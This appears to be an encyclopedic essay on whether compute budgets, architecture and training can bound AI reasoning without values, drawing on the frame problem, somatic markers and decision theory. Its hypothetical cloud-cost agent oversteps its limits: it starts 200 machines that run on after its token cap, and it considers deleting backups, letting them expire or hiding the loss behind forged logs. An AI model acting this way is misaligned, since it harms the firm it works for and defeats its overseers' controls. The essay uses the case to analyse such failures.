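# Whether compute budgets, architecture and training are enough to bound AI reasoning without values

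## What it means for reasoning to be bounded

Reasoning is bounded when something limits how long it lasts, what resources it uses, or which possibilities it covers. Human reasoning is bounded in all three ways, since people run out of time, get tired, and never think of most of the things they could do. Philosophers and AI theorists disagree about what supplies the bounds in an artificial system. Some hold that any capable reasoner needs values, because only values can determine what is worth considering and when it has considered enough. Sceptics who take an engineering view reply that machines have built-in bounds, because they run on a fixed stock of hardware for as long as somebody pays. On this view, unbounded reasoning belongs to the ideal agent of theory, which always picks the action with the highest expected utility and uses no time or resources to work it out.

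Much of the disagreement depends on what "bounded" and "values" mean, since each word has more than one meaning. Distinguishing these meanings requires some background on how current systems reason.

### How a language model reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and returns another, and calls each use of that function inference. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) defines a language model by this loop.

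The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts human writing well, and then adjust them further by rewarding good answers. A reasoning model has had extra training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model thinks longer mostly by writing more tokens, so its visible reasoning is easy to count.

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at one step. Anthropic's guide for Claude users, *Context windows*, compares it to working memory. In most current Claude models it holds up to a million tokens, including both what the model reads and what it writes. Generation stops when the window is full.

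An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests. The ordinary software that makes the calls is the scaffold, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes as mediating between the model and its environment. In the standard loop described by Tirmazi and colleagues, the scaffold sends the model the record of the task so far. The model replies with plain text or with a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, so unless someone adds another stopping rule, the model's output determines when the agent stops. Filling the context window doesn't end the loop, because the scaffold replaces a record that grows too long with a summary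 or a selection, a step called compaction.

Developers can also set an inference budget, which limits the tokens, time or money a system may use while answering or acting after training. Some budgets are advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a scheme in which the model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and paces its work accordingly, but may exceed the budget if it is in the middle of an action that would be worse to interrupt than to finish. With a hard cap, software outside the model stops the run at the limit, regardless of what the model would have written next.

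### Three limits and two senses of "values"

A *limit on length* guarantees that reasoning ends after some number of steps. A *limit on resources* caps the computing, money and time a system uses, including for work it starts on other machines. A *limit on scope* restricts which options and means the system will consider or accept.

A limit on resources also limits length. If every step uses at least an amount *c* of some resource, and total use is capped at *B*, there can be at most *B*/*c* steps. A limit on length doesn't limit resources, because a single step can be a command that starts a thousand machines. Limits on scope and length are also separate. An agent barred from opening customer records could compare its remaining options forever, and an agent capped at ten steps could open the records at step two.

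"Values" can mean utility, a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for the task. A utility can include a penalty for computing time, which gives an agent that acts on it a reason to stop once generating another thousand tokens would probably lower utility more than the extra reasoning would raise it. "Values" can also mean ethical values, concerns that rule out or disfavour some means and ends however useful they are for the task. Morgan and Wyner use this sense in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* when they discuss holding automated decisions to moral and deontic requirements (deontic requirements concern duty and prohibition). A designer can write an ethical concern into a utility as a large penalty, but a larger expected gain would outweigh that penalty, whereas it would not override an outright prohibition.

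### The sceptical argument and its rival

The engineering view fits into five lines.

1. Every built system runs on finite compute.
2. At each step it sees a finite context.
3. It searches with habits learned from human data, so it tries the kinds of thing people try and passes over most of the rest.
4. A system with these features reasons within bounds.
5. So values are not needed for the job of bounding its reasoning.

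Nobody seriously disputes the first two lines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that every known cognitive agent has limits of this kind, which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak called the "finitary predicament". In one of his examples, a person checks whether their beliefs are consistent. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2<sup>140</sup> combinations of true and false to check, about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the encyclopedia. Real reasoners therefore have to leave nearly everything unexamined.

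The problem is in the fourth line, where "within bounds" can mean any of the three limits. Finite compute eventually limits the resources that reasoning can use, and therefore its length, but that limit may be an entire data centre. Finite context limits how much the model can take in at once. Only the learned habits affect scope, and these are tendencies that may not hold in situations unlike the training data. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, concedes that any agent is bounded by its compute, interfaces, permissions and available actions, but adds that within those bounds it may combine tools in ways nobody foresaw and pursue subgoals nobody specified.

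The rival claim starts from the same finitude but concerns which options an agent considers. A finite agent never considers most of the courses of action open to it, and Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, asked what determines which ones it does. An agent that skipped options arbitrarily would not count as reasonable. Prior plans rule out some options, so someone who intends to teach tomorrow does not weigh up flights to Rio de Janeiro today. On Seidman's account, caring rules out others. His thesis, which he calls Exclusion, is that anyone who cares about an end is disposed to leave out of deliberation the courses of action she believes to be incompatible with it. He imagines a job hunter who cares about the survival of Tibetan culture and learns of an opening at a public relations firm that defends Chinese policy in Tibet. In normal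 circumstances, the job hunter drops the option without weighing the salary against his objection to the work.

These boundaries can move. When Seidman's agent finds no solution inside them, she first asks whether her goal is worth crossing the boundary set by the concern she holds least deeply. If she reaches boundaries she will not cross, she concludes that her problem has no acceptable solution and stops searching. Caring thus both limits the scope of her reasoning and gives it a stopping rule. In AI, the question of how a system picks out what is relevant is called the frame problem. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, considers the proposal that emotion solves it by focusing attention.

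Applied to machines, the claim is that a compute limit determines how many options a system examines but not which ones, so a capable system needs values, or something that serves the same purpose, to choose those options sensibly. Seidman himself allows that, if practical reason aims at maximising something, excluding options can be justified as a shortcut for a reasoner with limited capacity. A sceptic can answer that learned habits, copied from people who did care, are such a shortcut, and that the machine need not care about anything. The two sides then disagree about whether the copied habits still select options sensibly in cases that no human example covers.

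### An agent and a cloud bill

Suppose a firm rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider. At ten in the evening, it tells an agent to cut the bill by morning. It gives the agent access to the cloud account and a hard cap of two million tokens. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 writes about 65 tokens a second and costs $50 per million tokens written. If the cap counts only what the model writes, the full allowance lasts about eight and a half hours and costs $100. During the run, the record outgrows a million-token context window, so the scaffold compacts it and the work continues. The cap ends the run at about half past six if the agent has not finished by then. It limits the length of the run without relying on the agent's values.

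The token cap does not limit what the agent can spend on other things. At two in the morning, the agent starts 200 machines on the firm's account to test whether smaller servers could carry the load. The command takes perhaps a hundred tokens, or half a cent. If each machine costs $2 an hour, the firm is now paying $400 an hour that the token count does not include, and the machines keep running after the cap has halted the agent. By six that evening, they have cost $6,400, which is 64 times the price of the whole token allowance.

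Commercial caps have this gap too. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes, for Anthropic's customers, a session budget that covers the token cost of the model and any subagents (further model runs that the agent launches), but not rented servers. The software checks the total between requests, so the last request can overshoot. When the run reaches the cap, it pauses with its files intact until an operator raises or removes the limit. Foster describes a similar runaway, in which an agent monitoring a cloud deployment responds to an anomaly by ordering more resources, and the cost becomes apparent only after the budget is gone. Killing the process then may be too late, so he calls for enforcement that predicts spending and intervenes beforehand. The firm could simply set a second cap, on the cloud account itself, that blocks an order before it goes through. That would improve the accounting, and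 the sceptic can fairly say that it still needs no values in the agent.

The firm also pays every month to store backups of its data, and deleting them would lower the bill at once with no visible harm by morning. The agent can form the thought "delete the backups" in a few tokens and write the command in perhaps fifty. If its utility is next month's savings minus the price of its own computing, deletion ranks high. A smaller token budget would not rule this out. The smallest task budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, which is a hundredth of what the firm gave the agent but still four hundred times what the command needs. A tight budget might even favour deletion, because it takes less reasoning than redesigning the storage.

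The firm could withhold permission to delete. This protects the backups from that command, again without values inside the agent, and follows Foster's distinction between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. But someone has to think of each forbidden means in advance. An agent that cannot delete backups might shorten their retention period so that they expire on their own, or move them to cheap storage that takes days to read back. The people who write the permissions put their own values into the list, and an open-ended agent can find means that are not on it.

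### How much reasoning, and what it may conclude

The backups show why capping the amount of reasoning is a poor substitute for restricting its conclusions. Let *R*(*n*) be the set of conclusions a system can reach within *n* tokens. Any conclusion reachable in *n* tokens is also reachable with a larger allowance, so *R*(*n*) is a subset of *R*(*n* + 1). A cap at *N* tokens therefore removes only the conclusions that take more than *N* tokens to reach. If *F* is the set of conclusions the firm would forbid, a limit on scope has to remove *F* at every value of *n*, including the conclusions the system can reach in the first minute.

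Caps do somewhat limit the scope of what a model can plan. A scheme that deletes the backups, forges the logs and plants a plausible excuse takes more reasoning than deletion alone, so a tight enough cap would prevent it. Being able to produce an output also doesn't make a model likely to produce it. A model may be able to write "delete the backups" in four tokens but, because of its training, almost never do so, and how often it does is an empirical question.

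Different parts of the dispute call for different kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument and clinical cases of people with intact intelligence but impaired judgement bear on whether anything short of caring can pick out what matters. Decision theory addresses when another step of thought is worthwhile, and therefore how far utility alone can serve as a stopping rule. Formal results on computation establish what a finite window and a fixed architecture rule out with certainty. Controlled experiments can test whether a model's conclusions change in kind as the length of its reasoning varies. Assessing the sceptical argument's third premise, which concerns habits, requires comparisons between models with different training and records of agents that have worked unsupervised with real accounts and permissions.

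## The argument that reasoning needs values to know what matters

The argument for values starts from the frame problem, which first came up in a technical corner of AI.

### From painted objects to relevance

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could deduce the results of its actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the obstacle with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If somebody paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. The two rules yield only the new position, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can fix this by adding rules about what each action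 doesn't change. These rules are the "frame axioms" that gave the problem its name. *M* actions and *N* properties require nearly *M* × *N* of them, so a world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000.

Logicians have more or less solved this version. They found ways to formalise the common sense law of inertia, a default under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers kept the name for a wider problem, which is that a reasoner has to find the things that change before it can safely assume that everything else stays the same. The philosopher Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* tells a story about robots that fail to do this.

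A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb with it. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. The designers' last attempt, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant. It is still outside the room, listing the implications it must ignore, when the bomb goes off.

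R2D1 examines every item to decide whether to ignore it, which defeats the purpose. Dennett thought an intelligent agent needs to ignore most of its knowledge without looking through it first, and to ignore the right things in a wide variety of circumstances. A hard cap does not provide that ability. If the designers had given R2D1 one minute and told it to act on its best plan so far, it would have stopped thinking in time but probably pulled out the wagon with the bomb on it, as R1 did.

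What is relevant also depends on the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now empty. A list of what is relevant to each task helps only if the robot can tell which task it is doing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because a reasoner recognises each context by features that count as relevant only within some broader context. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

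### Feeling as a filter

Ronald de Sousa, a philosopher of emotion, proposed in 1987 that emotions determine what people ignore. They prevent paralysis, he wrote, by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning". A frightened person attends to the footsteps behind her and ignores the music from a window without first inferring that the music is irrelevant.

Dylan Evans turned this into a hypothesis about search, which Ransom explains in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* with a branching tree. The first row holds the possible actions, the second their consequences, and the third the consequences of those. If there are ten actions and every entry leads to ten more, the sixth row holds a million entries. Searching the tree requires a strategy for choosing which branch to extend and a test for whether a result is acceptable. Evans's hypothesis is that emotions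 provide both. Ransom objects that he never explains how emotions could determine which branch to extend. She suggests a rule on his behalf, "expand the most emotionally salient option first", but notes that it works only if people can react to an option before thinking about where it leads, perhaps because they have encountered it before.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a mechanism that would allow this. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, experience ties a good or bad bodily feeling to an outcome. When the person later considers an option that might lead to that outcome, the feeling returns, and if it is bad enough, it rules out the option before the person starts weighing alternatives. The philosophers Linquist and Bartol, whose analysis Ransom adopts, identified at least five separate functions these markers might have, from alerting someone that a decision is due to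 motivating them to carry it out. Among these functions, stopping deliberation limits its length and removing options limits its scope, so evidence that markers do one is not evidence that they do the other.

### Elliot and the gambling task

Damasio based the hypothesis on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The best known, described in *Descartes' Error* (1994), is a man he called Elliot. Elliot had a good career until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it along with damaged frontal tissue. Afterwards he still scored in the superior range on intelligence tests. In the laboratory he could list ways of handling an awkward social situation and predict what would follow from each, but after one session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether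 to sort papers by date, size or subject. He lost his job, and then his savings in a venture that friends had warned him against, and he recounted this without distress.

Damasio also described a patient with similar damage who had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man compared them aloud for nearly half an hour, considering his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested one of the dates, he accepted it at once. This is the closest of all the clinical stories to reasoning with no limit on length, though a suggestion from someone else was enough to end it.

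Elliot's case is enough to refute the claim that anyone who reasons well on tests will also choose sensibly in life. But it cannot establish that he chose badly because he lacked feeling, since the injury may have disrupted several functions, and his flat emotion and poor judgement could be separate effects of it. Clinicians also tend to see such patients because their lives have gone badly wrong, so people with the same injury who manage well may never be reported.

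To study more than single cases, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994. The player turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, and all four carry unpredictable penalties. Ten cards from a high-paying deck bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250, while ten from a low-paying deck bring in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually come to prefer the low-paying decks, while patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the high-paying ones. In a 1997 follow-up, the team also measured skin sweating as a sign of arousal. Ten healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a high-paying deck, even before they could say which decks were bad. Six patients showed no such response, and three of them kept choosing badly even after they had worked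 out which decks were worse.

Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland ran the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, which leaves less for an unconscious feeling to explain. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the bad decks pay out several times before the first penalty, so players must learn to prefer them and then reverse that preference. When they rearranged the cards in 2005 so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty with the original task may therefore have been in reversing a learned preference. This does not explain Elliot's indecision over the papers, but the gambling patients showed no such indecision; they chose readily and lost money. Because only money was at stake, even the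 original interpretation is about how feeling helps people pursue utility, and has no bearing on ethical values.

Ransom also objects that the patients gave reasonable answers to moral and social problems in the laboratory and showed no deficit in theoretical reasoning, although by hypothesis they could not call up their somatic markers. The markers therefore cannot be necessary for problems of that kind.

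### Knowing which situation one is in

In ordinary life, unlike in a laboratory problem, people have to select the relevant facts themselves, and Ransom's main objection is that feeling cannot do this for them. She accepts that emotions help people who already know what kind of situation they are in, but how a thing feels usually depends on the situation. A knife is useful when making supper but can be frightening in someone else's hands, and a student who has studied for a test feels differently about it from one who hasn't. Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor beards are. A person must therefore recognise the context before the appropriate feeling can arise, and recognising it already involves the hard part, which is selecting the relevant facts.

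Ransom considers whether some feelings are an exception, since they seem to need no context. A rabbit, for example, runs from a swooping hawk whatever it was doing before. She replies that few things have such a fixed meaning for humans, and that the frame problem is about explaining flexible responses to new circumstances rather than reflexes.

Her argument assumes that recognition comes first and feeling second. Seager, who defends de Sousa, describes cases in which they arrive together. A red light on the instrument panel terrifies a pilot instantly, although nobody is born afraid of red lights. According to de Sousa, children learn types of situation along with the normal responses to them, in what he calls paradigm scenarios, and stories and culture later add more. If the pilot learned the meaning of the light and the fear of it together, the fear does not require a separate act of recognition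 first. That seems a fair answer for practised situations, but it is less convincing for new ones. Seager allows that the mechanism sometimes fails badly, as it did for a man who cleaned fuel tankers and lit a cigarette lighter to see how full the tank was.

Catherine Elgin answers the regress by saying that salient features capture people's attention without their asking which rule made those the right features to notice, as Silenzi (2026) reports in *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making*. This would explain why people don't get stuck, but not why what they notice so often turns out to matter. Silenzi calls these two issues promptness and adequacy, and concludes that emotions secure promptness without guaranteeing adequacy. Among the critics she discusses, Dohrn asks why emotion should pick out what is relevant any better than chance would, and Wild points out that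 tossing a coin or asking a friend also narrows a decision. If a coin can make a decision prompt, so can a hard cap on compute, and anyone who thinks values are indispensable has to base the case on adequacy.

De Sousa also proposed that emotions imitate the way perception shuts out background knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, argues that emotions can direct attention without being closed off in this way. Being closed off makes them somewhat faster and, more importantly, prevents what a person knows from overriding them. Majeed imagines an aesthete who believes in savouring beauty wherever possible. In a dark alley, she will still attend to an unfamiliar noise rather than the lamplight on the wet pavement. The same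 feature keeps people afraid of a neighbour's dog that they judge to be harmless. A filter that argument cannot change limits scope dependably, but it is hard to correct when it is wrong.

### From people to any reasoner

Even if feeling does help people in this way, showing that every capable reasoner needs values takes more, including a link between feeling and value. Many philosophers hold that emotions are experiences of value, and Milona, in *What "Values" Are Emotions About?*, argues that the value concerned is the person's own reasons to act. A hiker's fear, for example, presents a charging bear as a reason to get out of its way. If Milona is right, emotions steer attention by presenting some things as reasons, and de Sousa's claim about emotion becomes a claim about values. These values need not be ethical. In another of Milona's examples, a driver's anger at someone who cut in presents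 the offence as a reason to retaliate.

The inference from people to everything that reasons is harder to defend. The "cognitive wheel" of Dennett's title is a design that works well but resembles nothing in biology, just as no large animal has wheels. He introduced the term to warn that an AI program might solve a problem without showing how people solve it. By the same reasoning, the way people solve a problem does not show how a machine must solve it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything a person believes could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Deise (2008), in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, replies that nothing could solve the frame problem on those terms, so people must rely on good-enough heuristics, including emotion.

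The engineer's candidate for a cognitive wheel is a trained network that ranks relevance by learned association. In the standard design of a language model, a mechanism called attention scores each earlier token for its relevance to the current one. If the scores are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, token *j* receives the weight *e*<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> divided by the sum of *e*<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> over all the tokens. A token that scores 10 points below another therefore gets less than a twenty-thousandth of its weight. Training sets the parameters that produce the scores. The network ignores a token simply by giving it a low weight, whereas R2D1 had to prove that each item was irrelevant and then add it to a list. The network still computes a score for everything it attends to, but each score is a small fixed calculation, and the network never goes item by item through the knowledge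 stored in its parameters. Dennett complained that Hume had explained thought by habits of association and left the mechanics to others, and trained networks now provide those mechanics.

It is less clear whether such habits are good enough in unfamiliar conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions arguments that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. Dennett complained that early AI systems built on stereotyped scripts did well when events went as expected but could not recover when they didn't, much like an insect stuck in a routine. Seager describes an image classifier from 2016 that correctly labelled a volcano, some foxes and some bananas, then labelled them all boletus mushrooms after the images were changed in ways people can barely see. That example is a decade old, and later language models rarely make the mistakes he quotes from GPT-3, such as naming Queen Elizabeth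 as the American president in 1600. His underlying worry is less dated. A network may agree with us about what matters in ordinary cases but rely on features that lead it to different judgments in other cases.

A defender of values could answer that the learned rankings are values, since they make some considerations count for more than others. On that broad definition, the sceptic who appeals to learned habits has already granted the point, and the two sides no longer disagree. Whether habits copied from people who cared about things retain some of that care is a separate question. A modest version of the argument still holds. A system needs at least a utility, because considerations are relevant to some end, and a system with no end, not even one taken from its instructions, would have no basis for ranking them.

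### Relevance and the backups

If the argument succeeds, it supports the claim that values limit the scope of reasoning. It doesn't show that they limit resources, since an agent with an excellent sense of what matters can still rent 200 machines and leave them running. Values limit the length of reasoning only indirectly, because a shorter list of options takes less time to compare. Even a short list doesn't guarantee quick reasoning, as Damasio's patient deliberated at length over just two dates.

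The limits that this argument places on reasoning depend on the agent's goal. Silenzi borrows the information scientist Birger Hjørland's definition of relevance, by which something is relevant to a task if it raises the probability of achieving the task's goal. By that definition, a good filter would prioritize options like deleting the backups for the agent told to cut the cloud bill. The risk that the firm might one day need those backups is irrelevant, unless the goal as the agent understands it includes keeping the firm's records safe. Unlike R1, which overlooked the bomb on the wagon, this agent could notice the danger and correctly judge that it has no bearing on the bill. To leave deletion out of consideration, it would need to care about the records as Seidman's job hunter cares about Tibetan culture, or to have learned the habits of people who care about them.

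## What decision theory says about when to stop thinking

A reasoner that knows what is relevant to a decision still has to settle how long to think about it. Classical decision theory does not answer this, because its ideal agent maximises expected utility (the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up) without spending any time on the calculation. From the 1950s on, economists, statisticians and computer scientists revised the theory so that the time and effort of thinking count against utility. Their revisions show how well a reasoner with a utility function but no ethical values can decide when to stop.

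### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform the classical calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler procedure, which he later called satisficing. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. In his example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers that much, without estimating what later buyers might pay. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. A player looking sixteen moves ahead faces about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. By searching only for a line that clearly won, Simon had to examine fewer than 100.

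Satisficing takes little computation, but its results can look foolish. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150 within five miles of a conference. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range.

An aspiration level also doesn't guarantee that the search ends. A seller who holds out for $15,000 will wait forever if nobody offers it. Simon's remedy was to let the level fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. He also described how a searcher who finds nothing satisfactory might consider a wider range of options. More persistent searchers widen the range further before lowering the level.

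Suppose the firm asks the agent to cut the cloud bill by 30%, and ordinary savings yield only 20%. If the agent lowers its aspiration level, it stops at 20% and reports back. If it widens its options instead, it may reach 30% by deleting the backups. Satisficing alone doesn't include anything like the concerns that limit how far Seidman's deliberator will widen her search.

Simon knew that a seller would not have to guess at an acceptable price if he knew the probability of every future offer. The lowest price he should accept today would then equal what he could expect to get by refusing it and continuing in the best way. In 1961, the economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to buying a used car, arguing that the buyer should search until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. Simon (1978) replied in his Nobel lecture that this rule reintroduces the original difficulty,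 because someone who faces a decision too complex to optimise is in no position to estimate the marginal costs and returns of searching for an answer.

### The value of one more step

The statistician I. J. Good accepted the more demanding standard. In 1971 he described type II rationality, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Under this standard, it can be rational to think very little. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), Jon Doyle compares calculating the best choice with flipping a coin. If the calculation would overrun the deadline, and a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, flipping the coin has the higher expected utility.

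Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a rule for each step of reasoning. The value of a computation *c* is

VOC(*c*) = E[max<sub>a</sub> EU(*a* | result of *c*)] − max<sub>a</sub> EU(*a*) − cost(*c*).

The first term is the expected utility of the action that will look best once the result of *c* is known, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. An agent should keep computing while any available computation has positive value, and act when none does.

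A computation is therefore worth running only if it might change the choice. Suppose the cloud agent has one plan that will save $500 a month and another with an even chance of saving $800 or nothing. The second plan is worth $400 on average, so the first looks better. If a simulation could show which result the second plan would give, the agent would save $800 half the time and $500 the other half, an average of $650. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than the $150 gain over acting at once. If the second plan would save either $350 or $450, no result could change the choice, and the agent should not spend anything on the simulation.

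### A search with diminishing returns

Suppose the agent is looking for a better arrangement of the firm's servers. It expects the first minute of search to add 10 units of value, the second 5, the third 2.5, and each later minute half as much as the one before. Each minute of search also uses up 2 units of value.

| Minutes of search | Total expected gain | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
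| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 8 | 10.75 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 20 | −0.02 |

The third minute adds 2.5 and costs 2, so it is worth taking. The fourth would add only 1.25, so the agent should stop after three minutes, with a net gain of 11.5.

If time spent thinking didn't count against the result, the agent would never stop on its own. Each further minute brings some expected improvement, and the total approaches 20 without reaching it. Good proved a related result in 1967, that an agent who maximises expected utility has no reason to turn down free, relevant information. Sven Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, finds an exception. Good assumed the agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule. If it is unsure of that, it can be rationally required to refuse free information. But this exception gives no stopping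 point to an agent that trusts its own future reasoning, as ideal agents such as AIXI do.

A hard cap at ten minutes ends the search, but by then thinking has used up everything it gained. With a one-minute cap, the agent gets 8 and misses the remaining 3.5. The section *Computational Limits* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* plots a similar curve for a program that can be interrupted at any time. The best time to stop that program is after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the result is worth less than the program's first guess.

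A three-minute cap would be perfect, but whoever sets it has to know how much each minute of delay reduces the value of the result and how quickly the gains from thinking shrink. If each minute took away 0.01 instead of 2, the ten-minute cap would be exactly right. The best cap also varies from problem to problem. On an easier task, where the first minute adds 1 and the gains halve after that, three minutes of search at the original 2 per minute would produce a net loss of 4.25. Doyle argues more generally that a reasoner does better by anticipating its limits than by running into them. One that simply draws conclusions until the deadline will succeed on one problem and fail on another that looks just like it.

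A cap does have one advantage over the value of computation, in that it works even when the agent's estimates are wrong. In the example, searching can add at most 20 and each minute subtracts 2, so it is never worth searching for more than ten minutes. But an agent that keeps expecting the next minute to add 3 will continue past that point, because each minute looks worthwhile on its own. Weighing expected gains against time gives a sensible stopping point when the estimates are good, but it can't guarantee a limit on length when they are bad.

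An agent can also underestimate the value of further thinking, because real searches often improve in jumps. If the first minute would add 1, the second would add 12, and each minute used subtracts 2, an agent that looks only one minute ahead won't start, though two minutes would bring a net gain of 9. Looking further ahead fixes this but takes more computation. Experiments are needed to show how well language models judge the value of further thinking, or even keep to a budget they have been given.

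The cost term can cover more than the agent's own thinking. If it includes the rent on the 200 machines, the agent has a reason to shut them down once they cost more than they save. But including the rent doesn't limit how much machine time the agent can use. An agent that expects every $400 of machine time to save $500 will keep renting until its expectations change or the firm's credit runs out.

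### Choosing the program in advance

Calculating the value of each computation is itself a computation, and a slow one. Russell and Subramanian avoid it by moving the choice from the agent to its designer. A machine *M* can run some set of programs, *L*<sub>M</sub>. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the average utility of what happens when program *l* runs on *M* in the environments *E* that the designer expects. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

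*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

that is, the program in the set that gives *V* its highest value. Delay counts automatically, since a program that thinks for too long gets worse results. Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that some real program meets. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, and at least one of them must have the best average score in tournament chess on that computer, even if nobody can say which.

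Russell and Subramanian work the idea out for a machine that reads handwritten addresses and has to route each letter before the next one arrives. The designer has a stock of procedures whose speed and quality are known. In a small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always 6 seconds, the designer should install the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has a higher expected value of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, because only the first finishes in time 50% of the time and both do 30% of the time.

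The designer does this arithmetic once. The finished machine then runs its procedures in order, without considering whether to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian therefore treat the utility function as external to the agent. The agent's program may represent it but doesn't have to.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the sceptic's appeal to learned habits. A language model that developers have rewarded for correct and reasonably short answers may stop reasoning at about the right point without calculating the value of anything. But training is not guaranteed to find the best program, and the best program for one set of environments may be a poor one elsewhere. For example, a mail sorter built for the usual rate of letters could jam every day in December, when more letters arrive.

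Russell and Subramanian also constructed a program that works under any degree of time pressure. It runs procedures designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and keeps the best result. On a sufficiently faster machine (four times as fast, in their simple example), its answer at every moment is at least as good as that of a program built for one particular deadline. But it cannot in general stop at the right time without some information about how much value is lost by waiting. The designer can supply the value lost per unit of time or an aspiration level, or arrange for a signal when the deadline arrives. This information is needed because two tasks can rank answers identically but have different best stopping times, if waiting loses more value in one than in the other.

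### Thinking about how long to think

An agent that decides for itself how long to think has to spend time on that decision too. Thorstad illustrates the resulting regress with someone choosing how much to save for retirement, which is problem *D*<sub>0</sub>. She could deliberate about it in several ways, so a fuller description of her problem, *D*<sub>1</sub>, includes the choice of a method. She could also choose the method in several ways, which gives *D*<sub>2</sub>, and so on without end. If acting rationally required solving the whole series first, no finite agent could act rationally.

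Engineers usually cut off the series of reasoning about reasoning at a low level. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, looked for the best way to divide time between planning how to solve a problem and solving it, and treated the time needed to work out that division as constant. Doyle observes that most systems rely on well-chosen defaults at the first or second level, because there is little useful information at higher levels. These practices are sensible, but they don't explain why stopping there is rational.

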